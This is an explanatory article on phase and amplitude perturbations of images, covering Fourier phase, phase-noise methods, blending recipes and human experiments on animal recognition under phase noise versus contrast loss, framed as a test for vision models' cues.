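# Phase and amplitude perturbations as tests of whether vision models use human-like image cues

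## What are the phase and amplitude of an image?

Phase and amplitude perturbations are controlled changes to the waves that make up a digital image. A wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase is the position of its crests and troughs. Vision scientists use these changes to study how people recognise scenes, and machine-learning researchers apply them to computer vision models. Disturbing the phases moves the waves out of alignment, which breaks up edges but leaves the strength of each wave unchanged. People can still recognise many photographs after the phases have been disturbed considerably. Some researchers have therefore proposed phase disturbance as a test of vision models, because a model that relies on the same properties of an image as people do should cope with it about as well as they do.

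### An edge made of waves

A single row of pixels is enough to show what phase does. Suppose the row alternates between dark bands and bright bands, so that a plot of its brightness is a square wave: flat, a sudden step up, flat again, a sudden step down. A sum of smooth sine waves reproduces it:

q(x) = (4/π) · [sin x + (1/3) sin 3x + (1/5) sin 5x + …]

The amplitudes shrink as the frequencies grow, so the wave with three cycles has a third of the amplitude of the first. Every wave rises through zero at x = 0, where the slope of (1/k) sin kx is 1 for every k, so each added wave contributes the same steepness. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, illustrate the effect of phase with a square wave of 100 components. At x = 0, the sum of these components rises 100 times as steeply as the first component alone, which forms the edge.

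If every wave keeps its amplitude but shifts by a quarter of its own cycle, or 90°, the waves all reach their crests at x = 0 instead of crossing zero there. The step becomes a narrow bright line (with 100 waves, its peak is about four times as high as the square wave's plateau). If each wave instead gets a different random shift, there is generally no point where they all have the same phase, and the row shows irregular ripples with neither edge nor line. All these rows have the same amplitudes. They also have the same overall contrast, because the variance of the brightness depends only on the amplitudes.

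### From a row to a picture

A photograph needs waves in two dimensions. These are gratings of light and dark stripes, each with an orientation and a spatial frequency, which is the number of cycles that fit across the picture. The Fourier transform measures how much of each grating a picture contains. For an image f that is N pixels wide and M pixels high, the value for the grating with u cycles across and v cycles down is

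F(u, v) = (1/NM) · Σ f(x, y) · exp[−2πi(ux/N + vy/M)]

where the sum runs over all pixels. F is a complex number, so it has a length and an angle:

F(u, v) = A(u, v) · exp[iφ(u, v)]

The length A is the grating's amplitude and the angle φ is its phase. All the values of A together form the amplitude spectrum, whose square is the power spectrum; all the values of φ form the phase spectrum. Adding the gratings up again, each with its own strength and position, returns the picture exactly:

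f(x, y) = Σ A(u, v) · cos[2π(ux/N + vy/M) + φ(u, v)]

A 256 by 256 pixel image has 65,536 brightness values. Its Fourier transform has roughly 33,000 independent amplitudes and as many phases, because the values for (u, v) and (−u, −v) describe the same grating.

Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, with wraparound at the border, leaves every amplitude unchanged. It changes each phase by an amount that depends on the frequency: 90° for upright stripes that repeat every four pixels, and only 1.4° for a grating whose single cycle spans 256 pixels. Raising the contrast multiplies all the amplitudes by the same factor and leaves the phases unchanged. The phase of any single grating is therefore little guide to what a picture shows. An edge depends on the phases of many gratings agreeing at one place.

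### Why photographs differ mainly in phase

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, photographed six scenes in England and Greece, all without buildings or roads, and measured their amplitude spectra. The scenes looked quite different, but in each of them amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency, so doubling the frequency roughly halved the amplitude. Six photographs are a small sample, and Field did not claim that they were typical, but later measurements found the same pattern. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, report that many researchers have found that power, which is the square of amplitude, falls as 1/f raised to an exponent near 2.

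Field's explanation is that natural scenes look statistically alike at every viewing distance. Frequencies close to f lie on a ring of circumference 2πf in the plane of all frequencies. If the power at each point of that ring is k/f², the energy between f and 2f is

∫ (k/f²) · 2πf df = 2πk · ln 2

and f has dropped out. Every doubling of frequency covers the same energy, so stepping closer to a scene, which moves all its details to lower frequencies, leaves the balance unchanged. Simoncelli and Olshausen list rival explanations. One points to edges, whose own power spectrum falls as 1/f²; another to the particular mix of sizes and distances among the objects in a scene. The law has exceptions whichever explanation is right, and Field names a field of grass and the night sky.

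Wichmann and colleagues conclude that because most photographs share nearly the same amplitude spectrum, most of what distinguishes one from another must lie in the phases. Amplitudes still account for some of the difference, because real spectra vary somewhat, for instance in how they divide their strength among orientations. Simoncelli and Olshausen illustrate the importance of phase with two pictures. Random noise with a 1/f spectrum contains no edges or contours, while a photograph with its spectrum flattened still has plainly visible lines and edges.

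### The swap demonstrations

Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) had already shown this by keeping the phases of a photograph and discarding its amplitudes. The result often looks like a sharpened, noisy copy of the original. Keeping the amplitudes and setting all phases to zero leaves a small bright region on a dark background, because every grating then has a crest at the same point.

Two years later, in *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (1981), Oppenheim and Lim described the amplitude-phase swap. They built one image from the amplitude spectrum of picture A and the phase spectrum of picture B, and a second image the other way round. Each looked most like the picture that had supplied its phases. *Phase Information and the Recognition of Natural Images* (2003), a conference poster, describes a swap between a flower and a tank. People usually see a tank when the flower's amplitudes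 are combined with the tank's phases. The effect is not limited to photographs. Oppenheim and Lim found that a recorded sentence stays intelligible when its phases are kept and all its amplitudes are set equal. They describe the same effect in crystallography, where researchers use Fourier sums to map the positions of atoms. Combining the phases from one crystal with the amplitudes from an unrelated one gave atomic positions closer to those of the crystal that supplied the phases.

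Piotrowski and Campbell demonstrated the swap in research on human vision in 1982. According to *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images* (Thomson, Foster and Summers, 2000), Piotrowski and Campbell also showed that people still recognise natural images after severe quantisation of the phases, which means rounding each phase to one of a few permitted values. Even with only four permitted values, no phase moves by more than 45°, so waves that crossed zero together still cross at nearly the same place. People therefore do not need precise phases to recognise a picture, even though phase matters a great deal to what it looks like.

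Oppenheim and Lim offered informal reasons why phase dominates, but said that none was conclusive. One is that phase preserves the location of features such as lines and points. Another is that setting all amplitudes equal amounts to dividing the transform by its amplitude A. In an ordinary photograph, A falls with frequency, so the division boosts the high frequencies, which strengthens the edges without moving anything.

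That argument works only if A is fairly smooth, and they gave a case where it fails. A steadily held vowel gets its identity from strong resonances in its amplitude spectrum, and flattening the spectrum removes them. Repeating visual patterns behave similarly. *Different symmetries, different mechanisms*, a study of symmetry perception, found that the structure of a perfectly regular pattern follows the amplitude spectrum in a swap. The relative importance of phase and amplitude varies even among natural photographs. Thomson and colleagues cite later work in which it depends on the image's phase spectrum.

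Discarding an image's amplitudes may not remove the information in them. For most images of finite size, the phases determine the amplitudes up to one overall scale factor, if the phases are sampled finely enough. Oppenheim and Lim used this fact to recover a picture of 128 by 128 pixels from its phases. They started from a guess, then repeatedly transformed it, replaced its phases with the known ones, transformed it back, and set everything outside the picture's frame to zero. After 50 rounds, the result was indistinguishable by eye from the original.

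### Global phase and local phase

A swapped image has edges in roughly the same places as its phase donor, so any viewer who goes by edges will name the phase donor, whether or not that viewer computes anything like a Fourier transform. We therefore can't conclude from the swaps that the brain performs a Fourier transform and then reads off the phases.

The physiology also counts against it. Researchers once thought the visual cortex performed a crude Fourier transform (Gladilin and Eils, 2015, *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation in vision*), but later models replaced this with filters that each cover a small area. Field wrote in 1987 that nobody seriously considered a global Fourier transform any longer, because cortical cells respond to local patterns and broad bands of frequency, so they are unsuited to picking out single Fourier components. Wichmann and colleagues also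 call the idea of a global transform untenable.

Such cells could measure local phase. *A Motion Detection Algorithm Using Local Phase Information* (Lazar, Ukani and Zhou, 2016) distinguishes this from global phase, which comes from transforming the entire image at once. To find local phase, one first multiplies the image by a window that fades out with distance from a chosen point, then transforms the result, so amplitude and phase depend on place as well as frequency. With a bell-shaped window, this is the same calculation as applying a Gabor filter, a short patch of stripes that scientists commonly use to model cells in the primary visual cortex. Neighbouring cells there tend to prefer phases about 90° apart. Field explains that the two responses in such a pair, R and I, together give the local pattern's phase and its strength, √(R² + I²). Other cells, called complex cells, respond to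 the pattern regardless of its phase.

In *The relative importance of local phase and local amplitude*, Morgan, Ross and Hayes (1991) performed the swap locally, cutting images into patches and exchanging the spectra patch by patch. The result resembled the phase donor when the patches were large, as in the global case, but the amplitude donor when they were sufficiently small. In a global transform, only phase fixes where things are. Their explanation is that the position of a small patch already gives the viewer this information, and that the viewer needs the texture inside the patch, which depends more on amplitude.

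Phase therefore matters more than amplitude in whole photographs, but not in small pieces of them. It also follows that disturbing the global phases always changes local amplitudes as well as local phases, even though the global amplitude spectrum stays fixed. For example, noise in the global phases lowers the contrast where an edge used to be and adds ripples to what was clear sky.

### Cues, and what "human-like" could mean

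Lazar and colleagues also reconstructed an image almost perfectly from its local phases alone, although small patches look like the image that supplied their amplitude. A picture can contain information that a viewer doesn't rely on. A *cue* is a property of the image, such as outline, texture or spectrum, that a viewer or a model uses to decide what the picture shows.

Three kinds of model are most often compared with people. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image and combines their outputs, layer by layer, into responses to increasingly large areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly updates its description of each patch using information from the others. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its matching text similar numerical descriptions. It can therefore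 classify a new picture by finding the written label that fits best. None of these models starts by taking a Fourier transform of the whole image. The cortex doesn't either, but this similarity doesn't mean that the models end up with the same cues.

When researchers call a model's cues human-like, they may mean that the model is as accurate as people on the same perturbed images. This is the easiest claim to check but also the weakest, because a person and a model that each name 75 of 100 pictures correctly may miss the same 25 pictures or 25 entirely different ones.

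A stricter meaning is that the model and people fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracies alone would predict. That is better evidence that they use the same cues, but the cues may still differ. If 25 of the pictures are very dark, a viewer who relies on outline and a viewer who relies on texture may both miss exactly those 25.

In the strictest sense, a model uses human-like cues if it bases its decisions on the same image features as people do. Neither accuracy nor shared errors can show whether it does when an image's outline, texture and spectrum all indicate the same answer. An experimenter has to separate the cues, either by altering one while holding the others as steady as possible or by making them indicate different answers, and then see what the model decides.

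## What does phase noise do to an image?

Phase noise of ±Φ shifts each grating in an image by its own random amount, up to Φ in either direction. The result is a copy of the original, faded by an amount that depends only on Φ, plus random texture with the same amplitude spectrum.

### Making a noisy photograph

A computer takes the Fourier transform of the image and adds a random offset δ to the phase of each grating, with every value between −Φ and +Φ equally likely. The amplitudes stay the same. Wichmann and colleagues used eight levels of Φ: 0°, 30°, 60°, 90°, 120°, 135°, 150° and 180°.

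The offsets can't all be independent. Each grating has two values, at (u, v) and (−u, −v), with opposite phases, and the inverse transform returns real brightness values only if those phases stay opposite. The experimenters therefore drew offsets for half of the values and gave each partner the same offset with its sign reversed. Loschky, Sethi and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Importance of Information Localization in Scene Gist Recognition* that four values are their own partners in an image with even width and height. One is the average brightness, at (0, 0), and the other three are at the highest frequencies the pixel grid can carry. These four get no offset because symmetry fixes their phases.

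A phase error at (0, 0) does the most damage because the value there, the average brightness, is usually far larger than any other in the transform. In *Effects of Spectral Amplitude and Phase Errors on Interpretability of Images*, Hsiao, Ip and Millane (2003) subtracted the average before adding phase errors. They found that without this step, the errors in the picture became unreasonably large and erratic.

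Wichmann's group transformed the red, green and blue channels of a colour photograph separately but added the same offsets to all three, so the waves that make up an edge move together in every channel. Different offsets for each channel would add colours that were never in the scene. A grey wall, for example, would break up into coloured blotches, because a pixel is grey only when its three values are equal.

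The inverse transform then turns the modified values back into a picture, and some pixels usually come out darker than black or brighter than white. Clipping them to the nearest permitted value lowers the contrast and alters the amplitude spectrum, which the procedure should leave unchanged. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and an image has a mean of 127.5 and a standard deviation of 60. After full phase randomisation, its pixel values roughly follow a bell curve, so about 3.4% fall outside the range. Halving the standard deviation to 30 reduces this to about 2 in 100,000, which is why Wichmann and colleagues halved the contrast of all their images before adding noise.

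Loschky and colleagues describe another solution. They first give every image in a set the same mean and standard deviation, then apply the same scale and shift to all of them so that the most extreme pixel in the set fits within the allowed range. This avoids clipping and keeps the images comparable, but a single extreme pixel can lower the contrast of the entire set.

### How much of the original survives

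Wichmann and colleagues do not split the noisy image into signal and noise, but the split follows from their definition of phase noise. Adding δ to a grating's phase multiplies its complex value F by exp(iδ). The average of exp(iδ) over all offsets is

s = (1/2Φ) · ∫ cos δ dδ = sin(Φ)/Φ

where the integral runs from −Φ to +Φ and Φ is in radians. The imaginary part, sin δ, averages to zero because positive and negative offsets are equally likely. Adding and subtracting this average gives

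F · exp(iδ) = s · F + F · [exp(iδ) − s]

The first term is the original grating in its original position, with its strength multiplied by a fraction s, the surviving signal. Since s is the same for every grating, the first terms add up to the original picture with its contrast multiplied by s.

The second term averages to zero, and its expected power is

A² · (1 − 2s² + s²) = A² · (1 − s²)

This is again the same fraction of A² for every grating, so the remainder is spectrum-matched noise, a random texture whose power spectrum has on average the same shape as the picture's own. Altogether,

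noisy image = s · original + spectrum-matched noise

The original supplies s² of the power and the noise supplies 1 − s².

| Phase noise | Surviving signal s | Power from the original | Power from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±30° | 0.95 | 91% | 9% |
| ±60° | 0.83 | 68% | 32% |
| ±90° | 0.64 | 41% | 59% |
| ±120° | 0.41 | 17% | 83% |
| ±135° | 0.30 | 9% | 91% |
| ±150° | 0.19 | 4% | 96% |
| ±180° | 0 | 0% | 100% |

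Small phase offsets do little harm. Offsets of up to ±30° remove only 5% of the signal. Signal and noise have equal power at about ±80°, and at ±120° the noise has nearly five times the power of the remaining signal.

The split agrees with an independent formula from Hsiao and colleagues for the expected squared difference between an image and its noisy version. Relative to the power of the image, they calculated this difference as 2 − 2 sin(Φ)/Φ, which is 2(1 − s). In the split, the fading of the original contributes (1 − s)² and the noise contributes 1 − s², which add up to 2 − 2s. When Hsiao and colleagues added random phase errors to real images, the average differences fitted their curve almost exactly.

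The surviving signal is also the expected correlation between the original and the noisy image. Wichmann and colleagues estimated it as the cosine of the average size of the offsets, which gives 0.71 instead of 0.64 at ±90°.

All these values are averages over many random draws. Photographs have much of their power in the lowest frequencies, where there are few gratings, so the offsets of just a few gratings can raise or lower the surviving signal. For an ideal 1/f image of 256 by 256 pixels, the surviving signal at ±120° has a standard deviation of about 0.05 across draws. Two photographs with the same nominal noise can therefore differ noticeably in how much of the original they retain.

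The noise also partly depends on the picture when Φ is small. Shifting a wave slightly is the same as adding a weak wave about a quarter of a cycle away, so at low levels the noise consists mainly of weak copies of the picture's own gratings, shifted by about a quarter of a cycle and with random signs. The noise is unrelated to the original phases only at ±180°.

### Weaker edges at the same overall contrast

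Phase noise reduces the contrast of edges, but no level of it changes the image's overall root-mean-square (RMS) contrast, which is the standard deviation of the brightness.

The square wave of 100 components shows how phase noise flattens an edge. Without noise, its edge was 100 times as steep as its first wave. A wave shifted by δ contributes cos δ of its former slope, and the average of cos δ is s. The edge is therefore about 64 times as steep as the first wave with noise of ±90°, and about 41 times as steep with ±120°. At ±180° the slopes cancel on average, and any remaining slope is equally likely to rise or fall.

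The lost contrast reappears as ripples. If the original wave alternates between −1 and +1, phase noise of ±90° shrinks its plateaus to about −0.64 and +0.64 and adds ripples with a standard deviation of 0.77. At ±120°, the plateaus are at 0.41 and the ripples reach 0.91. In both cases, the squares of the plateau height and the ripple size add up to 1, so the overall contrast doesn't change. When Wichmann and colleagues averaged many noisy square waves, the ripples cancelled out because they differed from wave to wave, leaving a clean square wave of lower contrast.

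Someone looking at a single noisy picture has no such average, so they also see what the noise adds. A matched contrast loss, which lowers an image's contrast to s, leaves the same amount of the original but adds nothing, so the sky in a photograph stays smooth.

White noise, like the static on a badly tuned television, has equal power at all frequencies. Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so white noise obscures their fine detail first. Phase noise instead gives every frequency the same signal-to-noise ratio, so it degrades fine and coarse structure equally.

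Phase noise also changes the distribution of pixel values. Rousselet, Pernet and colleagues (2008), in *Parametric study of EEG sensitivity to phase noise during face processing*, measured the distribution's skewness (lopsidedness) and its kurtosis, which is high when most pixels are nearly alike and a few differ greatly. They note that kurtosis especially seems to be associated with edges and contours. Fully randomised faces had a bell-shaped distribution, which became more skewed and more peaked as the original phases were restored.

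These statistics shrink much faster than the surviving signal. If we treat the noise as independent and Gaussian, skewness shrinks in proportion to s³ and excess kurtosis (kurtosis above that of a Gaussian) in proportion to s⁴. At ±90°, where 64% of the signal survives, about 26% of the skewness and 16% of the excess kurtosis remain. Whether people seem robust to phase noise therefore depends partly on the scale used. An observer who tolerates ±90° is tolerating half the range of Φ, the loss of about a third of the signal, and the loss of most of the excess kurtosis.

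### Blending phases, and what went wrong

Many experiments blend the image's phases with a completely random phase spectrum instead of adding offsets of limited size. They report the weight of the original phases as "phase coherence", which ranges from 100% for the original phases to 0% for random ones. The results depend on how the experimenter averages the original and random phase angles.

The obvious way to add phase noise, averaging the image's phase values with random ones, distorts the distribution of phases because phases lie on a circle. Phases of 170° and −170° are only 20° apart, but their numerical average is 0°, on the opposite side of the circle. In an equal blend, phases near 0° are about twice as common as they should be and phases near 180° almost disappear. Heidari-Gorji, Zabbah and Ebrahimpour (2018) describe a weighted sum of this kind in *A temporal neural network model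 for object recognition*. They used it to make pictures of faces and houses at ten noise levels for people and models.

Gratings with a phase of 0° all have a crest at the origin, usually a corner of the picture. Because the waves wrap around at the borders, a surplus of these gratings produces bright patches in all four corners, whatever the picture shows. Loschky and colleagues call these patches white corners. They occur only at intermediate blends of the original and random phases, because each set on its own is spread fairly evenly between 0° and 360°.

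Blending images with noise may have misled brain researchers. Wichmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Rainer and colleagues (2001), who used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to record anaesthetised monkeys' responses to blended images. The responses in visual cortex followed a V-shaped curve, lowest at intermediate noise, although recognition in people and monkeys only got worse as the noise increased. Dakin and colleagues (2002) pointed out that the blending itself could have caused the V. In support, Wichmann and colleagues cite later work by Olman and colleagues, who found no difference between the responses of primary visual cortex to normal and phase-scrambled images.

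Dakin and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the weighted mean phase. It treats each phase as an arrow of length 1, adds the arrows with their weights, and keeps the direction of the sum. For an original phase φ, a random phase ψ and a coherence w, the new phase is

φ′ = angle of [w · exp(iφ) + (1 − w) · exp(iψ)]

Rousselet and colleagues used this method at 11 levels of coherence. It removes the surplus near 0°, but Ales, Farzin and colleagues (2012) point out in *An objective method for measuring face detection thresholds* that equal steps in w do not produce equal steps in phase. At 75% coherence, a grating's phase can shift by at most about 19°, but below 50% it can take any value.

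Loschky and colleagues adapted another correction from a method called random image structure evolution. They blend the phase values as numbers, but a randomly chosen half of the phases always take a route that avoids 0°. That half gathers near 180° and cancels the bright corners. Ales and colleagues object to this family of corrections because the random choice of route can make closely matched images differ sharply in contrast, which can trigger spurious responses in recordings of brain activity.

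Their own solution was to move each phase along the shorter arc towards its random target. The distance to a random target is equally likely to be anything from −180° to +180°, so stopping at coherence c is equivalent to adding uniform phase noise within ±(1 − c) · 180°. Their 20 equal steps are therefore about 9.5° each in Φ.

Coherence percentages from different recipes are not interchangeable. The surviving signals below follow from the formulas, assuming the original phases are spread evenly around the circle.

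| Recipe | 75% coherence | 50% coherence | 25% coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend along the shorter arc | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Weighted mean phase | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Plain blend of phase numbers | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The correction that Loschky's group used leaves as much of the original signal as the plain blend does, because it removes the bright corners without restoring any of the original. An image at 50% coherence under the first two recipes therefore keeps as much signal as one with ±90° of phase noise, but under the third it keeps only as much as one with ±120°.

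### Adding scrambled noise, scrambling in windows and equalising power

A simpler way to get a similar result is to mix the pixels of the picture with those of a fully phase-randomised copy. If the weights add up to 1, the mix loses contrast because the two unrelated patterns partly cancel. An equal mix has only 71% of the original RMS contrast. Weights of s for the picture and √(1 − s²) for the scrambled copy give the same expected signal and noise power as phase noise. The amplitude spectrum then matches the original's only on average, because individual gratings reinforce or cancel each other. For most purposes that difference is small, and such images can share a scale with phase-noise images.

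Scrambling within local windows does not fit on that scale. Coggan, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)*, divided 680 by 680 pixel pictures into an 8 by 8 grid and randomised the phases in each window separately. No original phase information is left within a window, so s is 0. But the scrambled texture stays where the object was, and windows that showed only the plain grey background stay grey, so a viewer can still see roughly how large the object is and whether it is tall or wide. Randomising the phases across the whole picture would spread the object's contrast over the entire frame.

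The choice of scrambling method may also affect brain responses. Coggan and colleagues found that primary visual cortex responded more strongly to scrambled pictures than to intact ones, whereas Olman's group had found no difference. The two studies also used different kinds of pictures, so the scrambling method is only one possible reason for the discrepancy.

Power equalisation replaces each image's amplitude spectrum with the average of a set, multiplying every grating by the ratio of the average amplitude to its own. No grating moves, so edges stay in place, but gratings that were weak in the original image become stronger and can show up as faint texture. Ales and colleagues equalised 15 photographs of faces, and noise was visible in them even at 100% coherence. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), which compares people and models on twelve kinds of degraded image,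 therefore treats power equalisation, phase noise and low contrast as separate distortions.

Researchers often combine equalisation with phase noise, which changes how much information remains after full randomisation. Rousselet and colleagues gave all their face images the same amplitude spectrum before adding phase noise, so at 0% coherence nothing distinguished one face from another, and observers' accuracy was close to chance. Wichmann and colleagues let each photograph keep its own spectrum. At ±180°, where s is also 0, a picture dominated by upright tree trunks therefore still has mostly upright texture.

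## Which harms human recognition more, phase noise or a matched loss of contrast?

Phase noise harms human recognition more. Wichmann and colleagues compared the two directly and found that people detected animals in photographs less reliably with phase noise than with a loss of contrast meant to leave the same amount of the original image. People's accuracy with phase noise was still higher than a simple theoretical prediction, but quoting only that result would wrongly suggest that phase noise does less harm than the loss of contrast.

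### The animal experiment

Two photographs with the same amount of phase noise appeared side by side for 50 milliseconds, and the observer pressed the left or right mouse button to show which one contained an animal. An observer who only guessed would be right on half of the trials.

The pictures came from a set of 700 photographs of birds, mammals and insects in natural surroundings and 700 of landscapes, plants and rock formations. The researchers left out scenes with people and, because of their regular structure, scenes that were mainly buildings or streets. No observer saw the same photograph twice, so nobody could recognise a noisy picture from an earlier clean version.

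Thirteen people did the task with black-and-white pictures and 13 with colour pictures. Each completed 50 trials at each of the eight noise levels. In a separate experiment with the same task, they each completed 50 trials at each of five contrast levels (5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%). These percentages are relative to pictures whose contrast had already been halved, so "100%" means half the contrast of the original photograph. Each average is based on 650 trials, so its standard error is at most 2 percentage points, ignoring differences between observers.

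Observers' accuracy stayed close to 100% with phase noise up to ±90°, where noise makes up 59% of the picture's power. It was above 75% at ±120° and just above chance at ±180°. When contrast was reduced instead, observers were essentially guessing at 5% contrast, but were correct more than 75% of the time above 25% contrast.

Colour improved recognition under phase noise by 2 to 3 percentage points. With reduced contrast it made essentially no difference, except at the highest level. One possible reason is that lowering the contrast also fades the colours, while phase noise moves them around without making them paler overall.

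The task is easy because an observer only has to decide which of two pictures is more likely to contain an animal, and a glimpse of a leg or an eye may be enough. People score lower when they have to choose among 16 categories, so ±120° is not a general limit on what people can recognise.

### Better than a straight line

Wichmann's group first predicted accuracy by assuming that recognition is proportional to the contrast of local features such as edges. They estimated that phase noise of ±90° leaves 71% of the edge contrast and ±120° leaves 50%. If accuracy rises linearly from 50% at zero contrast to 100% at full contrast, observers should be right about 85% of the time at ±90° and 75% at ±120°. Observers did significantly better than predicted in every case.

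The researchers found this counterintuitive. Phase noise lowers the contrast of edges and also does other damage, so it should harm recognition at least as much as the loss of contrast alone.

Using a straight line was a mistake because human accuracy rises steeply at low contrast and then levels off near the ceiling. The line gives an accuracy of 62.5% at 25% contrast, but above that contrast observers scored more than 75% with pictures that had no phase noise. People score above the line with both faded and noisy pictures, so doing so doesn't show which kind is harder to recognize.

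Macé, Thorpe and Fabre-Thorpe (2005) found a similar tolerance of low contrast in *Rapid categorization of achromatic natural scenes*. They briefly flashed greyscale photographs and asked people to respond only if they saw an animal. Accuracy was about 70% with only 10–12% of the initial contrast. The 25% level in Wichmann's experiment is comparable, at 12.5% of the original contrast, although the tasks differ.

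The group's interpretation changed. In a poster on an early version of the experiment, Braun, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2002) reported that accuracy "closely followed" the correlation between the original and noisy images. They concluded that phase matters through its effect on local features. A year later, *Phase Information and the Recognition of Natural Images* added the measured effect of contrast. With pictures shown for 100 milliseconds, people did slightly better than the simple prediction but significantly worse than they did with reduced contrast. The abstract of the 2006 paper keeps the sentence about accuracy following the correlation, then reports that phase noise did more harm. Someone who reads only the first of these statements could easily conclude that the loss of contrast explains everything.

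### Worse than with faded pictures

A fair comparison uses people's actual accuracy at each contrast instead of the straight line. For each contrast level, Wichmann and colleagues calculated the amount of phase noise that should leave the same edge contrast. They matched 50% contrast to phase noise of ±120°, and 25% contrast to ±151°. They then plotted the accuracies from both experiments on the same scale.

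People recognised the faded pictures significantly better than the phase-noise ones, both in colour and in black and white. The loss of edge contrast therefore can't account for all the harm phase noise does to recognition. This is the valid comparison because it assumes nothing about how accuracy depends on contrast, and the same people did the same task in both experiments.

The comparison depends on matching the pictures correctly, and the researchers' matching rule is slightly wrong. They took the edge contrast to be the cosine of the average size of the phase offsets, which is cos(Φ/2) for noise of ±Φ. The surviving signal is instead the average of the cosines. For example, offsets of 0° and 120° average 60°, whose cosine is 0.5, but their individual cosines are 1 and −0.5, which average 0.25.

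The exact value differs from the rule by one factor:

s = sin(Φ)/Φ = cos(Φ/2) · [sin(Φ/2)/(Φ/2)]

With any noise, the factor in square brackets is below 1, so the rule overestimates how much survives, except at ±180°, where both values are zero.

| Phase noise | Paper's rule, cos(Φ/2) | Exact surviving signal, s |
|---|---|---|
| ±60° | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| ±90° | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| ±120° | 0.50 | 0.41 |
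| ±135° | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| ±150° | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The matching error favours the faded pictures. Pictures with ±120° of phase noise kept 41% of their signal but were compared with faded pictures that kept 50%, so some of the difference in accuracy comes from the mismatch. An exact match would pair 50% contrast with ±109° of phase noise instead of ±120°, and 25% contrast with ±142° instead of ±151°.

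Wichmann and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that a gap remains after this correction. In their abstract, they report 75% accuracy with phase noise of ±120°, where 41% of the signal survives. Accuracy was similar for faded pictures at about 25% contrast. People therefore needed roughly 1.6 times as much signal with phase noise. The original rule gives a ratio of 2, which exaggerates the difference.

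The size of the remaining gap depends on the exact accuracy at ±120°, which the results section describes as well above 75%. If observers still scored 75% at about ±142°, there would be no gap at that level of accuracy. That seems unlikely, since accuracy falls almost to chance by ±180°, but settling the question would require a significance test with the corrected matches.

### Why the noise does extra damage

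A matched contrast loss can be undone. If every brightness difference in a picture has shrunk to 41% of its original size, dividing each difference by 0.41 restores the picture. An observer with perfect eyesight could do this and then add phase noise to the restored picture, so they could never do worse with the faded picture than with the noisy one. Phase noise can't be undone this way without knowing the random offsets.

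Human vision compensates for low contrast. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, attribute this to contrast gain control, in which the visual system takes account of the average contrast nearby. In their 16-category experiment, people's accuracy was above 90% at full contrast and fell to chance only at 1% contrast.

Gain control helps with faded pictures but not with noisy ones, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a cell's response to an edge is the edge's contrast divided by the sum of 0.05 and the total contrast around it, and both contrasts are 1 in the original picture. The response is then 1/1.05, or 0.95. After fading to 41%, it is 0.41/0.46, or 0.89, almost as strong as before. With phase noise of ±120°, the edge also has 41% of its contrast on average, but ripples keep the total contrast at about 1, so the response is 0.41/1.05,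 or 0.39. The value of 0.05 is arbitrary, and real gain control is more complicated, but any mechanism that divides by the total contrast will behave similarly.

The added noise also masks the picture, from an animal's outline to the texture of its fur. White noise interferes less with recognition. When Geirhos and colleagues added a moderate amount of it, human accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%. They suggest that people see such noise as a layer in front of the picture. Phase noise is harder to separate from the picture because its spectrum matches the picture's.

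Conrey and Gold (2009) measured how well people recognise patterns in different kinds of noise, compared with an ideal observer that makes the best possible use of the information. People came closest to the ideal in low-pass noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, and were furthest from it in high-pass noise. The noise in a phase-randomised photograph is also strongest at low frequencies, which suggests that people make fairly good use of the information phase noise leaves and that much of their loss in recognition is unavoidable. However, Conrey and Gold tested patches of stripes and three-dimensional objects, not natural scenes.

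Wichmann and colleagues instead argue that phase noise disrupts edges and object boundaries at several spatial scales at once, which a loss of contrast doesn't do. The two explanations are compatible, since a broken edge is a faded edge with added noise. They differ on whether explaining the result requires the visual system to have a special sensitivity to the alignment of waves across scales, or whether ordinary masking is enough.

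To test this, experimenters could mix each photograph with a fully scrambled copy of itself, using the weights that give the same signal and noise power as phase noise. If people recognized these pictures as well as ones with phase noise, masking would account for the extra harm to recognition. If they still did worse with phase noise, the cause would have to be how its offsets rearrange the picture's own waves. Wichmann's group tested only phase noise and low contrast, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

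At ±180°, where phase is fully randomised, contrast loss harms recognition more than phase noise does. The surviving signal is zero, so the matching faded picture is uniform grey and observers can only guess. With phase noise, they still scored slightly above chance, which the researchers attribute to the amplitude spectrum because it keeps some of the picture's dominant orientations. The order must therefore reverse somewhere before ±180°, but the researchers tested no noise level between ±150° and ±180° that could show where.

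### Why gratings gave a different answer

Earlier experiments often measured people's sensitivity to phase with much simpler patterns, by shifting one grating relative to another, though some altered the phases of whole photographs (Huang, Kingdom and Hess, 2006).

Burr (1980), in *Sensitivity to spatial phase*, combined a grating with another of three times its frequency and measured how far their relative phase had to change before people noticed. The threshold was about 30° at every frequency where both gratings were clearly visible. People were most sensitive when one of the two patterns they compared had its gratings aligned as in a square wave.

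Such a shift also changes the pattern's contrast. The first two waves of the square wave, sin x + (1/3) sin 3x, add up to a peak of 0.94. Shifting the faster wave by 30° raises the peak to 1.06 and lowers the trough by the same amount. The difference between the brightest and darkest places therefore grows by 12%, even though both amplitudes stay the same. An observer could notice this increase without registering phase.

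Badcock pursued this possibility in the 1980s by converting people's phase thresholds into changes in local contrast. According to Wichmann and colleagues, Badcock concluded that the visual system codes the contrast and position of local features and has no direct access to the phases of individual gratings. On this account, a phase change should matter only as much as the contrast change it causes. The comparison with faded photographs contradicts this prediction.

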